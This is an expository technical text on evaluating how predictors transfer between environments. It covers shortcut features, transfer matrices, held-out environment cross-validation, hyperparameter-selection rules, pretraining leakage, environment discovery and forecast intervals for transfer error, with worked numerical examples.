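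$$D_{\mathrm{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_S |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz, \qquad D_{\mathrm{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_T \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

Both numbers lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to values that are rare in either environment.

Suppose half the X-rays at hospital A carry a mark, and 90% of the patients with marked X-rays have the disease, compared with 10% of the others. Half the X-rays at hospital B also carry the mark, but the percentages are swapped. Between A and B, $D_{\mathrm{div}}$ is 0 and $D_{\mathrm{cor}}$ is 0.8. At hospital C, every X-ray carries a mark that never occurs at A, so between A and C, $D_{\mathrm{div}}$ is 1 and $D_{\mathrm{cor}}$ is 0.

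A predictor that uses only the mark is wrong for 10% of patients at hospital A and 90% at hospital B. Its error at hospital C depends on how it responds to a mark that wasn't in its training data. A predictor that uses the lungs might also do poorly at C, just because the pictures are unfamiliar. Hospital B therefore gives much better evidence about whether a predictor uses the shortcut, while hospital C gives much better evidence about how well it handles new inputs.

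Nobody has a list of such features for real photographs, so Ye and colleagues estimate the two numbers with a neural network. They train it to tell which environment a labelled example came from, then estimate how the features it has learned are distributed in each environment. Camera-trap photographs from different sites and tissue slides from different hospitals show mostly diversity shift, while coloured digits and a modified collection of celebrity faces show mostly correlation shift. The estimates rely on both environments having the same labelling rule and outcome frequencies, although reweighting the data can fix unequal frequencies. They also describe only the data, so the network may pick up a difference that a disease classifier never uses.

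Unfamiliar scenery weakens the camera-trap results as evidence of a shortcut. New sites mostly have scenery that the classifier has not seen before, so some of the extra errors that Beery and colleagues found may come from that unfamiliarity rather than from a false link between scenery and species.

The kind of shift also affects which training method looks best. In Ye and colleagues' tests, Invariant Risk Minimization reached 60.2% accuracy on the coloured digits, compared with 29.9% for ERM. On the camera traps, Invariant Risk Minimization reached 42.0% and ERM 42.6%. Ye and colleagues recommend testing any new method on both kinds of shift.

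### Three ways to split the data

The simplest design uses one training environment, A, and one test environment, B. One trains and tunes the predictor on part of A, then measures the transfer gap between B and the rest of A. Only A needs enough labelled data for training, unless one also wants the transfer excess, which requires training in B too. The result holds only for transfer from A to B. If A has two types of scanner and B has only one of them, a predictor may transfer well from A to B and badly from B to A.

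With $k$ environments, one can train a predictor in each and test it in all of them, as Torralba and Efros did with six image collections. This gives a transfer matrix with $k$ in-distribution errors on the diagonal and $k(k-1)$ transfer errors elsewhere. Each column includes the error of a predictor trained in that test environment, so computing the excess requires no further training. The matrix shows which environments resemble each other and which one is associated with high transfer errors. This design requires enough labelled data to train a predictor in every environment, and the training sets should be equal in size, or a large environment will look like a good source merely because it has more data.

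In held-out environment evaluation, one trains the predictor on $k-1$ of the $k$ environments together, tests it on the remaining environment, and repeats this until each environment has been left out once.

| Design | Predictors to train | Transfer errors | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 1 | 1 | How a predictor from A does in B |
| All ordered pairs | $k$ | $k(k-1)$ | Which relations change, and between which environments |
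| One left out | $k$ | $k$ | How a predictor trained on everything available may do somewhere new |

### What pooled training can conceal

A predictor trained on a pool of environments can pass a test that a predictor trained in any one of them would fail. Suppose the three-variable example has four hospitals with $s=1$, two with $c=1$ and two with $c=-1$, so the laboratory reading rises with the disease at two hospitals and falls at the other two.

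A predictor trained at one of the four hospitals has an error of 0.5 at hospitals where $c$ is the same and 3.5 where it is reversed, so error rises sevenfold in eight of the twelve ordered pairs. If the predictor is instead trained on three hospitals pooled together and tested on the fourth, the two values of $c$ partly cancel in the pool, and the weight on the reading shrinks in magnitude from 1/2 to about 0.12. The error is then 0.96 in the pool and 1.28 at the hospital left out. This gap of 0.32 is about a tenth of the 3.0 gap between hospitals with opposite $c$.

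The gap is smaller because the pooled predictor relies less on the reading, so its error of 1.28 is the right figure for anyone who plans to use that predictor. But the test does not show that the relation between reading and disease reverses from one hospital to another, so a developer who later retrains the model on data from a single hospital would get no warning.

Pooling can also hide a failure when the pool contains an environment very similar to the one left out. A flexible network may learn to recognise each type of scanner and apply a different shortcut to each. The shortcut for the test hospital's scanner will keep working if another hospital in the pool has the same type. Leaving out all the hospitals with that type of scanner together would expose the shortcut.

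Averaging over the held-out environments hides failures in a third way. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested predictors that combine several types of input. One task was to diagnose motor faults from vibration and sound. They trained with ERM on three operating conditions and tested on the fourth, holding out each in turn. Accuracy averaged 69.90%, but it was between 76% and 84% on three of the conditions and 42.25% on the other. A model trained directly on that condition reached 99.83%, so the condition itself is not especially hard.

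Pairwise errors have their own flaw, because each predictor trains on less data than a pooled one. One method that Dong and colleagues tested on videos of people, animals and cartoon characters averaged 69.38% accuracy after training on two of the groups and 63.60% after training on one. The smaller training set alone may explain part of that difference. A fair comparison would train the pooled predictor on no more cases than each single-environment predictor.

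### Internal-external cross-validation

Medical researchers use held-out environment evaluation, which they call internal-external cross-validation. Their environments, called clusters, are usually hospitals, general practices, countries or earlier studies. According to *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, one team used the method to compare ways of predicting heart failure in 871,687 people from 225 general practices in England.

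De Jong and colleagues describe the procedure in detail. The analyst fits the model to all clusters but one, tests it on the patients in the remaining cluster, and records its performance with a standard error. After repeating this for every cluster, the analyst combines the results by random-effects meta-analysis, which separates real differences between clusters from sampling noise. The meta-analysis gives an average and a prediction interval, the range in which performance in a new cluster will probably fall. With fewer than ten clusters, no current method can estimate the real differences well, so an interval based on only five hospitals is not very reliable.

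The model needs a baseline risk for the cluster left out, and the choice of baseline determines what the test measures. De Jong and colleagues allow the researcher to fit it to that cluster's patients if there are enough of them. The test then measures how well the model does after a local adjustment. To test how well the model would do in a hospital that will use it without adjustment, the researcher has to take the baseline from the other clusters.

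The final model is fitted anew to all the data, as *Developing clinical prediction models* advises. The procedure therefore measures how well a method of building models performs, and the final model itself does not undergo this test. The procedure still uses the data better than developing a model at one centre and testing it at the others, which *Untapped potential of multicenter studies* calls very inefficient. The same review cautions that good results do not guarantee that a model will work in populations or types of care that none of the centres represents. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* adds that the model's developers usually run the procedure themselves, so it lacks the independence of an outside evaluation.

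### Choosing settings without the test environment

Researchers usually choose a network's training settings, such as the learning rate and when to stop, by trying several combinations and keeping the one with the best score on validation data. In a transfer test, validation data from the training environment may favour settings that transfer poorly, but using validation data from the test environment lets information about that environment influence the choice.

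Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, examined how much this matters. Researchers had published many methods meant to beat ERM in new environments, but each had tested them under different conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test, DomainBed, with nine methods and seven image datasets. They left out each environment in turn, tried 20 random settings for each method, and repeated the whole study three times, which meant training 45,900 networks. They chose among the settings by three rules:

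- **Training-environment validation** keeps the setting with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. It assumes that the test environment resembles them.
- **Leave-one-environment-out validation** works inside the training set. It leaves out each training environment in turn, keeps the setting with the best average accuracy on the ones left out, and retrains on all of them. It assumes that training and test environments come from the same population of environments.
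- **Test-environment validation**, or "oracle" selection, keeps the setting with the highest accuracy on data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to compare methods. They include it for reference and limit it to one look per setting, at the end of training.

The rule made more difference than the method. These are the accuracies for ERM:

| Rule | Average of seven datasets | Camera traps |
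|---|---|---|
| Training-environment validation | 67.0% | 47.2% |
| Leave-one-environment-out validation | 63.8% | 46.2% |
| Test-environment validation | 68.9% | 52.7% |

Using the test environment to select models raised accuracy on the camera traps by 5.5 points. Under any one selection rule, no method beat ERM's average by more than one point. The later conference version, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), reports the same result across 58,000 networks. The paper gives the number of methods as fourteen but lists thirteen. None of the improvements over ERM was statistically significant.

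Training-environment validation seems to do better on average than leave-one-environment-out validation, but about four-fifths of ERM's 3.2-point difference comes from the coloured digits alone. Ye and colleagues argue that training-environment validation may be unsuitable for that kind of data. When a shortcut works in training but reverses in the test, the setting with the highest training accuracy often relies most on the shortcut. Choosing a validation rule therefore means assuming what kind of shift will occur, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that anyone who proposes a method should also specify how to choose its settings.

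Dong and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 for models that combine inputs such as video, sound and text. They compared nine methods, including ERM, on 95 combinations of training and test environments, using training-environment validation and 7,402 networks. The gains over ERM varied by task, although they describe them as marginal. The best method beat ERM by about one point at judging sentiment, five points at recognising kitchen activities from video and sound, and eight points at diagnosing motor faults (78.23% against 69.90%). These margins somewhat overstate the advantage of the specialised methods, since each compares ERM with whichever method scored highest on that task. The best method also changed from task to task, and the one that did best on the kitchen videos came last on the motors, below ERM.

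Dong and colleagues also report an "oracle", but theirs is a model trained on data from the test environment. Its error is the baseline for transfer excess. It classified 99.87% of the motor faults correctly on average, so ERM's excess error was about 30 points, far more than any of the methods removed.

### Leakage

Information about the test environment can also reach the predictor in other ways, most obviously when the same case appears in both environments, such as a patient who has visited two hospitals. In the usual version of a dataset of rotated digits, every environment contains the same 1,000 handwritten digits, rotated by a different angle in each. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz considered this a leak and gave each environment its own digits.

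Pretraining is harder to deal with. Most image classifiers start from a network that has already learned to label ImageNet, which may contain pictures much like those in the test environment. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for signs of this by comparing networks trained fully on the training environments with networks in which only the last layer was trained, leaving the pretrained features unchanged. If good results in the test environment came from what the network learned in the training environments, training the whole network should work better.

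Updating the whole network often did not give higher accuracy than updating only the last layer. On pictures of household and office objects in four styles, updating only the last layer gave an average accuracy of 67.9%, compared with 65.5% for the whole network. This advantage appeared mostly in environments that resembled ImageNet. In another dataset, updating only the last layer did slightly better on photographs (97.7% against 97.4%) but far worse on sketches (45.9% against 77.1%). When Yu and colleagues started with a network pretrained on unlabeled images, updating the whole network did better on the object pictures (57.3% against 43.4%).

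They interpret this as leakage from the labels in the pretraining data. The evidence is consistent with that interpretation, but also with others. Training the whole network can damage good features, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, and features learned without labels may be less useful until further training adapts them.

Yu and colleagues propose two changes to the standard test. They suggest starting from a network pretrained without labels, or from random weights, and testing each trained model in several environments, because it is harder to tune a model to three environments than to one. They measured how much accuracy a model gains when its settings are chosen using the test data. On a collection of photographs grouped by surroundings, such as grass or water, this gain fell from 1.26 points with one test environment to 0.72 with three. For another group of environments in the same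 collection, it fell from 0.49 to 0.10.

With both changes, the ranking of ten training methods shifted. One method rose from seventh to second and another fell from third to eighth, while a method called SWAD stayed first. Yu and colleagues made the changes together, so their rankings do not show how much each contributed.

Whether to avoid pretraining depends on the purpose of the test. A developer who will use a pretrained network should test that network, and Yu and colleagues agree that strong pretraining makes sense when the aim is only to get the best performance. The test is misleading only if the pretraining data cover the test environment better than they cover the places where the predictor will be used. For example, the data may include public photographs from the test hospital but none from the next hospital to use the predictor. A pretrained network is a problem either way for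 someone studying whether a training method finds causal features, because the network's features may depend little on the training environments.

### Data without environment labels

Some datasets come with no record of where each case originated. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, propose a way to divide such data into two environments that differ in a shortcut. It works in four steps:

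1. Split the training data at random into two halves and train one network on each.
2. During training, have each network predict the cases in the other's half. Where it confidently predicts a different label from the recorded one, replace the recorded label with the prediction, with a probability that grows with its confidence. With two classes, a prediction made with 90% confidence replaces the label 80% of the time.
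3. Repeat this with different settings and keep the pair of networks that ends with the most changed labels.
4. Put every case that both networks classify correctly, by its original label, in one environment, and every case that at least one of them gets wrong in the other.

Training on the changed labels makes both networks rely more on the shortcut. Suppose most of the waterbirds in a dataset appear on water. A network that has learned to classify birds by the background will mislabel a waterbird on land, and the other network is then trained on that wrong label. Eventually both networks rely mainly on the background, and most of their errors are on birds whose background is unusual for their type.

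Pezeshki and colleagues used the resulting environments to train a classifier with a method that gives more weight to groups with larger errors. On the bird photographs, accuracy for the worst group was 88.1%, compared with 86.5% with human-labelled environments and 66.4% with ERM. Results were less reliable elsewhere. With another training method, accuracy for the worst group of online comments was 44.6% using the discovered environments and 71.1% using the human labels.

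XRM assumes that the shortcut is easier to learn than the stable feature. Pooled data cannot confirm this, as Pezeshki and colleagues show with two sets of coloured digits that look identical once pooled. When shape was the stable feature, their method reached 71% accuracy in the test environment and ERM reached 37%. When colour was the stable feature, their method reached 57% and ERM reached 85%. Choosing correctly between the two methods requires outside knowledge, such as a record of which environment each case came from.

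The discovered environments are also unsuitable for estimating out-of-distribution risk. Because the second one consists of cases that the networks got wrong, a similar predictor trained on the first will probably do badly on it even if there is no shortcut. The second environment also includes blurred and wrongly labelled pictures. The method can still suggest shortcuts to test. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the first environment contained planes in blue skies and deer on green land, and the second contained less typical pictures of both. A researcher could then collect pictures of planes and deer against other backgrounds and run an ordinary transfer test.

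## Computing transfer scores and their uncertainty

With three or more environments, it is best to fill a whole transfer matrix. The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the cases in each environment at random into a training part, a validation part and a test part. If a patient contributes several cases, keep them all in the same part.
2. Choose a training size that every environment can supply, and take that many cases from each training part.
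3. Train one predictor in each environment by the same method, using only that environment's validation part to choose settings.
4. Measure the error of every predictor on every test part. Enter it in the row of the training environment and the column of the test environment.
5. Repeat with new splits and new random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in training, such as a network's initial weights). Record the mean and standard deviation of each entry.

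The diagonal entries are the references for transfer excess, as in *Critically examining the Domain Generalizability of Facial Expression Recognition models* (2021). The test parts must stay out of training and tuning. Otherwise, the reference predictor's error will be too low, and every excess in its column will be too high.

K-fold cross-validation makes better use of the data in a small environment. One divides the data into K parts, tests on each part after training on the others, and averages the K errors (Liang, 2025, *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*).

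*Benchmarking community drug response prediction models* (Partin, Vasanthakumari and colleagues, 2025) followed most of this procedure with five datasets on how strongly drugs inhibit cancer cells. The researchers split each dataset ten times, using 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, and filled a five-by-five matrix for each of six kinds of predictor. Their score was $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the mean outcome, and negative for worse ones. Within datasets, the six kinds of predictor averaged between 0.63 and 0.78. All six did much worse when tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on, and many of those scores were negative.

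The datasets in that study range from 4,941 to 286,665 measurements, so the training sets differed greatly in size. Predictors trained on the largest dataset transferred best, which Partin and colleagues say is probably because of its size and the variety of its cells and drugs. A second run with equal training sizes would help separate those two explanations.

Unequal training set sizes also distort the excess error. A reference predictor trained on 4,000 cases is weaker than one trained on 200,000, so comparing it with an imported predictor trained on far more data makes the increase in error from transfer look too small. A developer who plans to use a predictor trained on all the available data should test that version too, and report its error next to that of the size-matched one.

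Repeating the training captures only some of the uncertainty. In Partin and colleagues' study, each repeat changed the training data, but a transferred predictor was tested on the same target outcomes every time. The standard deviations off the diagonal therefore leave out the uncertainty from having a limited number of test cases. For an error rate $p$ measured on $m$ independent cases, the standard error from this source is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$, or 1.3 percentage points for a rate of 22% and 1,000 cases.

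### A worked matrix

Suppose the procedure gives these error rates, in percent, for a classifier in three invented environments:

| Trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| B | 14 | 10 | 28 |
| C | 25 | 24 | 12 |

The predictor from A is wrong for 22% of cases in B and 8% in A, so the transfer gap is 14 points. A predictor trained in B is wrong for 10% of cases there, so the transfer excess is 12 points and the ratio to the reference is 2.2. The gap is 2 points larger than the excess because B is slightly harder than A, even for a predictor trained there. The same calculations for all six transfers give:

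| Transfer | Error (%) | Gap (points) | Excess (points) | Ratio to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 22 | 14 | 12 | 2.2 |
| B to A | 14 | 4 | 6 | 1.8 |
| A to C | 30 | 22 | 18 | 2.5 |
| C to A | 25 | 13 | 17 | 3.1 |
| B to C | 28 | 18 | 16 | 2.3 |
| C to B | 24 | 12 | 14 | 2.4 |

Averaging the errors in each row is a common way to compare training environments, but it can mislead because each row covers different test environments. The predictor from A has a higher mean transfer error than the one from C (26% against 24.5%), but it was tested in C, the hardest environment, while the one from C was tested in A, the easiest. Their mean excesses are nearly equal, at 15 points for A and 15.5 for C. B is the best source by either measure, with a mean error of 21% and a mean excess of 11 points.

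The columns are more useful to someone deciding whether a site needs its own training data. *Critically examining the Domain Generalizability of Facial Expression Recognition models* reports the smallest drop in each column, which compares the local model with the best imported one. In the invented matrix, the smallest excess is 6 points in A, 12 in B and 16 in C. Even the best imported predictor makes more than twice as many errors in C as the local one, so collecting data there would be worthwhile. These minimums are slightly too low if one uses the same test cases to pick the best predictor and to report its error.

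### Asymmetric transfer

The excess from A to B is 12 points, twice the excess from B to A, but the difference could be due to chance. With 1,000 test cases in each environment, the difference of 6 points has a standard error of about 2.1 points if the four errors involved are independent. The standard error is usually smaller, because predictors tested on the same cases tend to make some of the same mistakes. With 200 cases, it is about 4.8 points, and a difference of 6 is only weak evidence that the two excesses really differ. Variation between seeds adds to both standard errors.

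Large asymmetries occur in real data. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) trained networks on large image collections to recognise altered versions of the same picture, a task that needs no labels. Networks tested on the collection they were trained on had almost equal losses, 1.761 for YFCC and 1.759 for CC. The network trained on YFCC had a loss of 2.202 on CC, and the one trained on CC had a loss of 1.971 on YFCC. The excess was therefore 0.44 from YFCC to CC and 0.21 from CC to YFCC, and a difference in difficulty between the collections can't explain this asymmetry.

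One possible cause of such an asymmetry is coverage, for example if hospital A treats only adults and hospital B also treats children. Another is a shortcut that works in only one environment. If a scanner mark accompanies the disease at A but is unrelated to it at B, training at A favours a predictor that uses the mark, which will do badly at B. A predictor trained at B has no reason to use the mark, so it should do fairly well at A. Both causes produce much the same matrix, so distinguishing them requires looking at which patients the predictors get wrong.

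An asymmetry doesn't show which variables cause which, that the predictor from B uses causal features, or even that the two predictors use different features. In the three-variable example, with $c$ fixed at 1, the excess is 0.45 when moving from $s=1$ to $s=4$ and 0.18 in the reverse direction, although both predictors use the same two inputs. Symmetry isn't reassuring either, since a shortcut that reverses between two environments can produce an equally large excess in both directions.

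### Ratios and references

Ratios are popular because they seem to make environments of different difficulty comparable. *A Deeper Look at Facial Expression Dataset Bias* (2019) argues that accuracies alone reveal little about transfer, because datasets differ in difficulty and in the number of images per class. It prefers the percentage drop from a model's accuracy on its own dataset to its average accuracy on the others.

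That score depends on whether it is computed from accuracy or from error rate. In the invented matrix, the accuracy of the predictor from A falls from 92% to an average of 74%, a drop of about 20%, while its error rate rises from 8% to 26%, an increase of 225%. The score also depends on how well the predictor performs in its own training environment. The accuracy of the predictor from C falls by only 14%, from 88% to 75.5%, although its average excess is at least as large as that of the predictor from A.

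*A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) objects to the percentage drop on similar grounds, because the same drop means different things for a model that scores near perfect on its own collection and one that scores low there. It adds that if a model is unreliable on its own collection, we can conclude little from its results on others.

Partin and colleagues found this problem when they divided each transferred score by the same predictor's score on its own dataset. One kind of predictor, tCNNS, had a relatively high ratio, largely because its scores within datasets were low (an average $R^2$ of 0.63). Another kind, HiDRA, reached 0.72 on the GDSCv1 dataset when trained there, but averaged only about 9% of that score on the other datasets. They therefore report the absolute scores alongside the ratios.

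Dividing by the error of a predictor trained in the test environment answers a more useful question, namely how far the transferred predictor falls short of what is possible there. Andrews and colleagues define two such ratios. Let $\rho$ be a training method, $M$ the training data and $S$ a sample from the target environment. Then $\rho(M)$ is the predictor that the method produces, and $e(\rho(M), S)$ is its average loss on $S$, which they call the transfer error. Their other scores are

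$$\text{normalised transfer error} = \frac{e(\rho(M), S)}{\min_{\hat\rho \in \mathcal{R}} e(\hat\rho(S), S)}, \qquad \text{transfer deterioration} = \frac{e(\rho(M), S)}{e(\rho(S), S)}$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of all the methods under comparison. Normalised transfer error compares the transferred predictor with the best predictor that any of these methods produces from the target data. Transfer deterioration compares it with the predictor that its own method produces from those data, so it is the ratio version of transfer excess.

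Transfer error suits choosing a predictor when the total number of mistakes or the total cost matters. Normalised transfer error suits comparing methods across targets of very different difficulty. The two scores rank methods the same way on a single target, because the denominator is the same for every method. Their averages over several targets can rank methods differently, because the same increase in error raises the ratio more on easier targets. An extra 5 percentage points of error adds 0.5 to the ratio where the best predictor is wrong 10% of the time, but only 0.17 where the best is wrong 30% of the time.

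Transfer deterioration is useful for deciding whether to collect data in the target environment and retrain, but like transfer excess, it is a poor way to choose between methods. Suppose a simple rule has an error of 21% when transferred from A to B and 20% when retrained in B. Its deterioration is 1.05, so retraining would barely help. The classifier in the matrix has a deterioration of 2.2, but retraining cuts its error to 10%, half that of the retrained rule.

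The choice of denominator also determines which errors the score discounts. Liang distinguishes error from a model missing a relation in the data from error due to inputs that carry too little information. If people name different prices for the same lottery, no model that sees only the lottery can predict all the prices. When there are many observations of each distinct input, one can estimate this unavoidable error with a table of the best prediction for each input. Dividing by the lowest achievable error adjusts for unavoidable error, but dividing by a weak model's error also discounts error from relations the weak model misses.

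Neither ratio shows whether the transferred predictor is any use at all. Liang describes a score called completeness, which Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) introduced and which adds a naive baseline:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\mathrm{Err}_{\text{baseline}} - \mathrm{Err}_{\text{model}}}{\mathrm{Err}_{\text{baseline}} - \mathrm{Err}_{\text{best}}}$$

The calculation was designed for a single environment, but it also works for a transferred predictor. Suppose that always guessing the most common class is wrong 40% of the time in B and 30% of the time in C. The predictor from A then achieves $(40-22)/(40-10) = 60\%$ of the possible improvement in B. It achieves none in C, because its error there is also 30%. The ratios of its error to the reference error, 2.2 in B and 2.5 in C, do not show this difference.

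### In-sample and held-out denominators

Andrews and colleagues compute both denominators in sample. They fit the reference predictor to the target sample and measure its error on those same cases, whereas the transferred predictor is tested on cases that were not used to fit it. They acknowledge that this favours the reference predictor and mention cross-validated error as an alternative.

Whether the reference error is held-out or in-sample matters a great deal for flexible predictors. Suppose the reference predictor in B is wrong for 10% of held-out cases but only 2% of the cases it was trained on. If a predictor transferred from A is wrong for 22% of cases in B, its ratio is 2.2 with the held-out reference and 11 with the in-sample one. A predictor trained on other cases from B would have a ratio of about 1 with the held-out reference but about 5 with the in-sample one, even though the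 environment hasn't changed. Held-out ratios can fall below 1 by chance, or because the transferred predictor had more training data.

The bias is probably small in Andrews and colleagues' data. Most groups of people gave thousands of answers about the same 27 lotteries, so a predictor that sees only the lottery can't memorise individual answers. A neural network trained on photographs can memorise the answer for each one because nearly every photograph is different, so testing it requires a held-out reference.

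### Forecast intervals for a new environment

A developer usually wants to know the error in an environment that isn't in the matrix. Andrews and colleagues construct an interval for it from three ingredients: $n$ tested environments, a chosen number $r$ of training environments, and a quantile $\tau$. They train on every possible choice of $r$ environments, test each predictor on each of the other environments, and pool all the errors. The interval runs from the $1-\tau$ quantile of the pooled errors to the $\tau$ quantile. If the new environment and the tested ones are independent draws from one population, the interval contains the new error with probability at least

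$$2\tau\,\frac{n-r}{n+1} - 1$$

The same method works for normalised transfer error, transfer deterioration and many other scores. It makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution of errors.

With 44 environments, one training environment at a time and $\tau = 0.95$, the interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. It is guaranteed to cover at least 81% of new errors, not 90%, because the pool leaves out every error that involves the new environment, and those errors could all be extreme.

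Forty-four environments give $44 \times 43 = 1{,}892$ transfer errors, and the 95th percentile is the 1,798th smallest. A matrix that included the new environment would have $45 \times 44 = 1{,}980$ transfer errors. If all 45 environments are draws from the same population, any of them could equally well have been the new one, so the new error is equally likely to be any of the 1,980. Adding numbers to a list can't raise its 1,798th smallest value, so the 1,798th smallest of the full 1,980 is no larger than the observed 95th percentile. The new error therefore falls at or below the observed 95th percentile with probability at least $1{,}798/1{,}980$, or 90.8%. The chance that it exceeds the upper limit is at most about 9.2%, and by symmetry so is the chance that it falls below the lower limit, so it falls between the limits with probability at least 81%.

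This is a guaranteed minimum for the coverage. Andrews and colleagues also prove a maximum, which is about 91% here if no two errors are equal.

The guarantee is weak when there are few environments. With five hospitals and one training hospital at a time, even the interval from the smallest to the largest of the 20 transfer errors has guaranteed coverage of only 33%. For the three environments in the invented matrix, the two-sided guarantee is 0, and the one-sided guarantee is only that a new transfer error is at most 30% with probability one half. A 90% guarantee requires at least 39 environments if it is two-sided and at least 19 if it is one-sided.

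The guarantee improves with more environments but not with more cases per environment, although extra cases may change the errors themselves by giving each predictor more training data. Even with many environments, the forecast interval won't shrink to a point, because errors differ from one environment to the next. Andrews and colleagues also give confidence intervals for the mean and median transfer error, which should become narrower as the number of environments grows. Someone deciding whether to install a predictor at one hospital needs the forecast interval, because the error there may be far from the average over hospitals, even if that average is known precisely.

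### A target from another population

The assumption of a single population fails if, for example, researchers run their tests mainly at teaching hospitals and the developer sells mainly to rural ones. Andrews and colleagues therefore weight each pooled error in proportion to a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of its test environment in the target population divided by its probability in the tested population. If 20% of tested hospitals and 60% of future customers are rural, and the two populations are otherwise alike, the ratio is $0.6/0.2 = 3$ for a rural hospital and $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$ for any other. An error measured at a rural hospital then counts six times as much as one measured elsewhere, and the interval runs between quantiles of the weighted errors.

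The guarantee becomes weaker as the populations grow apart. If every likelihood ratio lies between $1/\Gamma$ and $\Gamma$, the guaranteed coverage is

$$2\tau\,\frac{n-r}{n+\Gamma^2} - 1$$

For 44 environments with $\Gamma = 3$ and $\tau = 0.95$, this is 54%. If the ratios are unknown, as they often are, one can choose a plausible $\Gamma$ and compute the highest upper limit that any ratios within those bounds would produce. No choice of weights can account for a kind of environment that the tested population never contains.

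### Transfer of economic models and flexible methods

Andrews and colleagues applied these methods to data on how much people value lotteries with two possible prizes and given probabilities. The data come from 44 groups of people in 14 papers, with 72 to 8,906 answers per group. The researchers compared two economic models, expected utility and cumulative prospect theory, with two flexible methods, a random forest and kernel regression. Expected utility, the simplest model, has one parameter for risk aversion, while cumulative prospect theory also allows people to misjudge probabilities. Kernel regression predicts from the outcomes of similar training cases.

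The flexible methods had a slight advantage within 38 of the 44 groups. The table gives the average error within groups as a multiple of the forest's, followed by the 81% forecast intervals for training on one group and testing on another.

| Method | Error within groups | Transfer error (dollars) | Normalised transfer error | Transfer deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.21 | 2.56–16.41 | 1.04–2.14 | 1.00–1.30 |
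| Cumulative prospect theory | 1.06 | 2.46–15.99 | 1.02–2.62 | 1.00–1.82 |
| Random forest | 1 | 2.71–31.39 | 1.02–6.42 | 1.02–6.42 |
| Kernel regression | about 1 | 2.75–33.62 | 1.02–5.33 | 1.01–5.29 |

Expected utility has the largest error within groups but the lowest upper limit for normalised transfer error. The flexible methods' upper limits are at least twice those of prospect theory on both ratios and about twice on the raw error. A developer who looked only at errors within groups would probably choose the forest and sometimes get a very bad result in a new group.

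The intervals overlap, but this doesn't mean that the methods transfer equally well. Much of each interval's width comes from differences between pairs of groups, which affect all the methods. Comparing two methods on the same pair removes that variation. The forest had a lower error than prospect theory in about 35% of pairs, but rarely by much. In the worst pair, its error was almost 33 times that of prospect theory.

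A few unusual training groups may account for much of the forest's upper tail. In three groups, every lottery had the same prizes and only the probabilities varied. Andrews and colleagues fitted a simple rule to predict the ratio of the forest's error to prospect theory's. The predicted ratio was 5.47 for the 129 pairs in which one of these groups supplied the training data, and 1.43 for the rest. Those 129 pairs are about 7% of the total, enough to strongly affect a 95th percentile.

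A small example from the paper shows why such training data hurt a flexible method. Suppose the only training lottery is an even chance of \$10 or nothing, which people value at \$3. A decision tree fitted to it predicts \$3 for every lottery. An expected utility model uses the same value to estimate risk aversion. If a new lottery pays \$20 with probability 0.1 and \$10 otherwise, and people value it at \$11, the expected utility model predicts about \$10.80 and the tree predicts \$3.

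When the lotteries stay the same, the economic models lose most of this advantage. One paper contributed 30 groups from different countries. Of these, 29 valued the same 27 lotteries, and the other valued 23 of them. In this subset, the methods had indistinguishable forecast intervals for raw transfer error. The intervals for the two ratios still differed somewhat, though those for the forest and prospect theory were closer than in the full data.

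The 30 groups from one paper also raise doubt about the intervals. They account for 870 of the 1,892 pairs, and they are hardly independent draws because they share a design and a research team. Andrews and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with each of the 14 papers as one environment. The flexible methods still transferred worse, but the guaranteed coverage fell to 65% because there were so few environments.

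The size of the advantage also depends on other choices. Training on three groups at a time made the forest's interval considerably narrower, although in this version of the test the flexible methods' settings were also chosen by cross-validation between groups. When the largest pooled error replaces the 95th percentile, kernel regression no longer differs much from prospect theory. Its highest normalised error is 6.8, compared with 6.0 for the full version of prospect theory, 7.3 for a version with one parameter, and 33.2 for the forest.

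Andrews and colleagues also checked whether a different target population could reverse the comparison between prospect theory and the forest. At the 95th percentile, the upper limits for both ratios were no higher for prospect theory than for the forest under any weighting of the tested groups. For raw transfer error, however, the forest did better under some weightings.

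## Testing the features separately from the final predictor

Most neural networks consist of a feature map and a final predictor, which is often a simple weighted sum of the features. Transfer error measures both parts at once. When a network fails at a new hospital, its features may lack the information needed there, or they may be adequate and the final predictor may weight them wrongly. In the second case, fitting a new final predictor can fix the problem, and this takes far fewer labelled cases than retraining the whole network.

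We can test the features separately from the final predictor by freezing the feature map, fitting a new final predictor to some labelled cases from the new environment, and measuring its error on the remaining cases. If the error falls to that of a network trained entirely in the new environment, the fault was in the original final predictor. Any error above that level comes from the features, provided there were enough cases to fit the new predictor well.

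How much of an increase in error is attributed to the features, and how much to the final predictor, depends on where one divides the network. In the three-variable example, the predictor $X_1/2 + X_2/2$ has an error of 0.5 in training and 3.5 at a hospital where $c$ is −1. If the features are $X_1$ and $X_2$ themselves, refitting the weights at the new hospital gives $X_1/2 - X_2/2$, which has an error of 0.5, so the final predictor accounts for the whole increase. If the feature map instead adds the two inputs and the final predictor halves the sum, the original predictions are the same, but refitting can change only the multiplier. The best multiplier at the new hospital is −1/2, which gives an error of 1.5, so the final predictor accounts for 2 of the 3 points of excess error and the feature map for 1.

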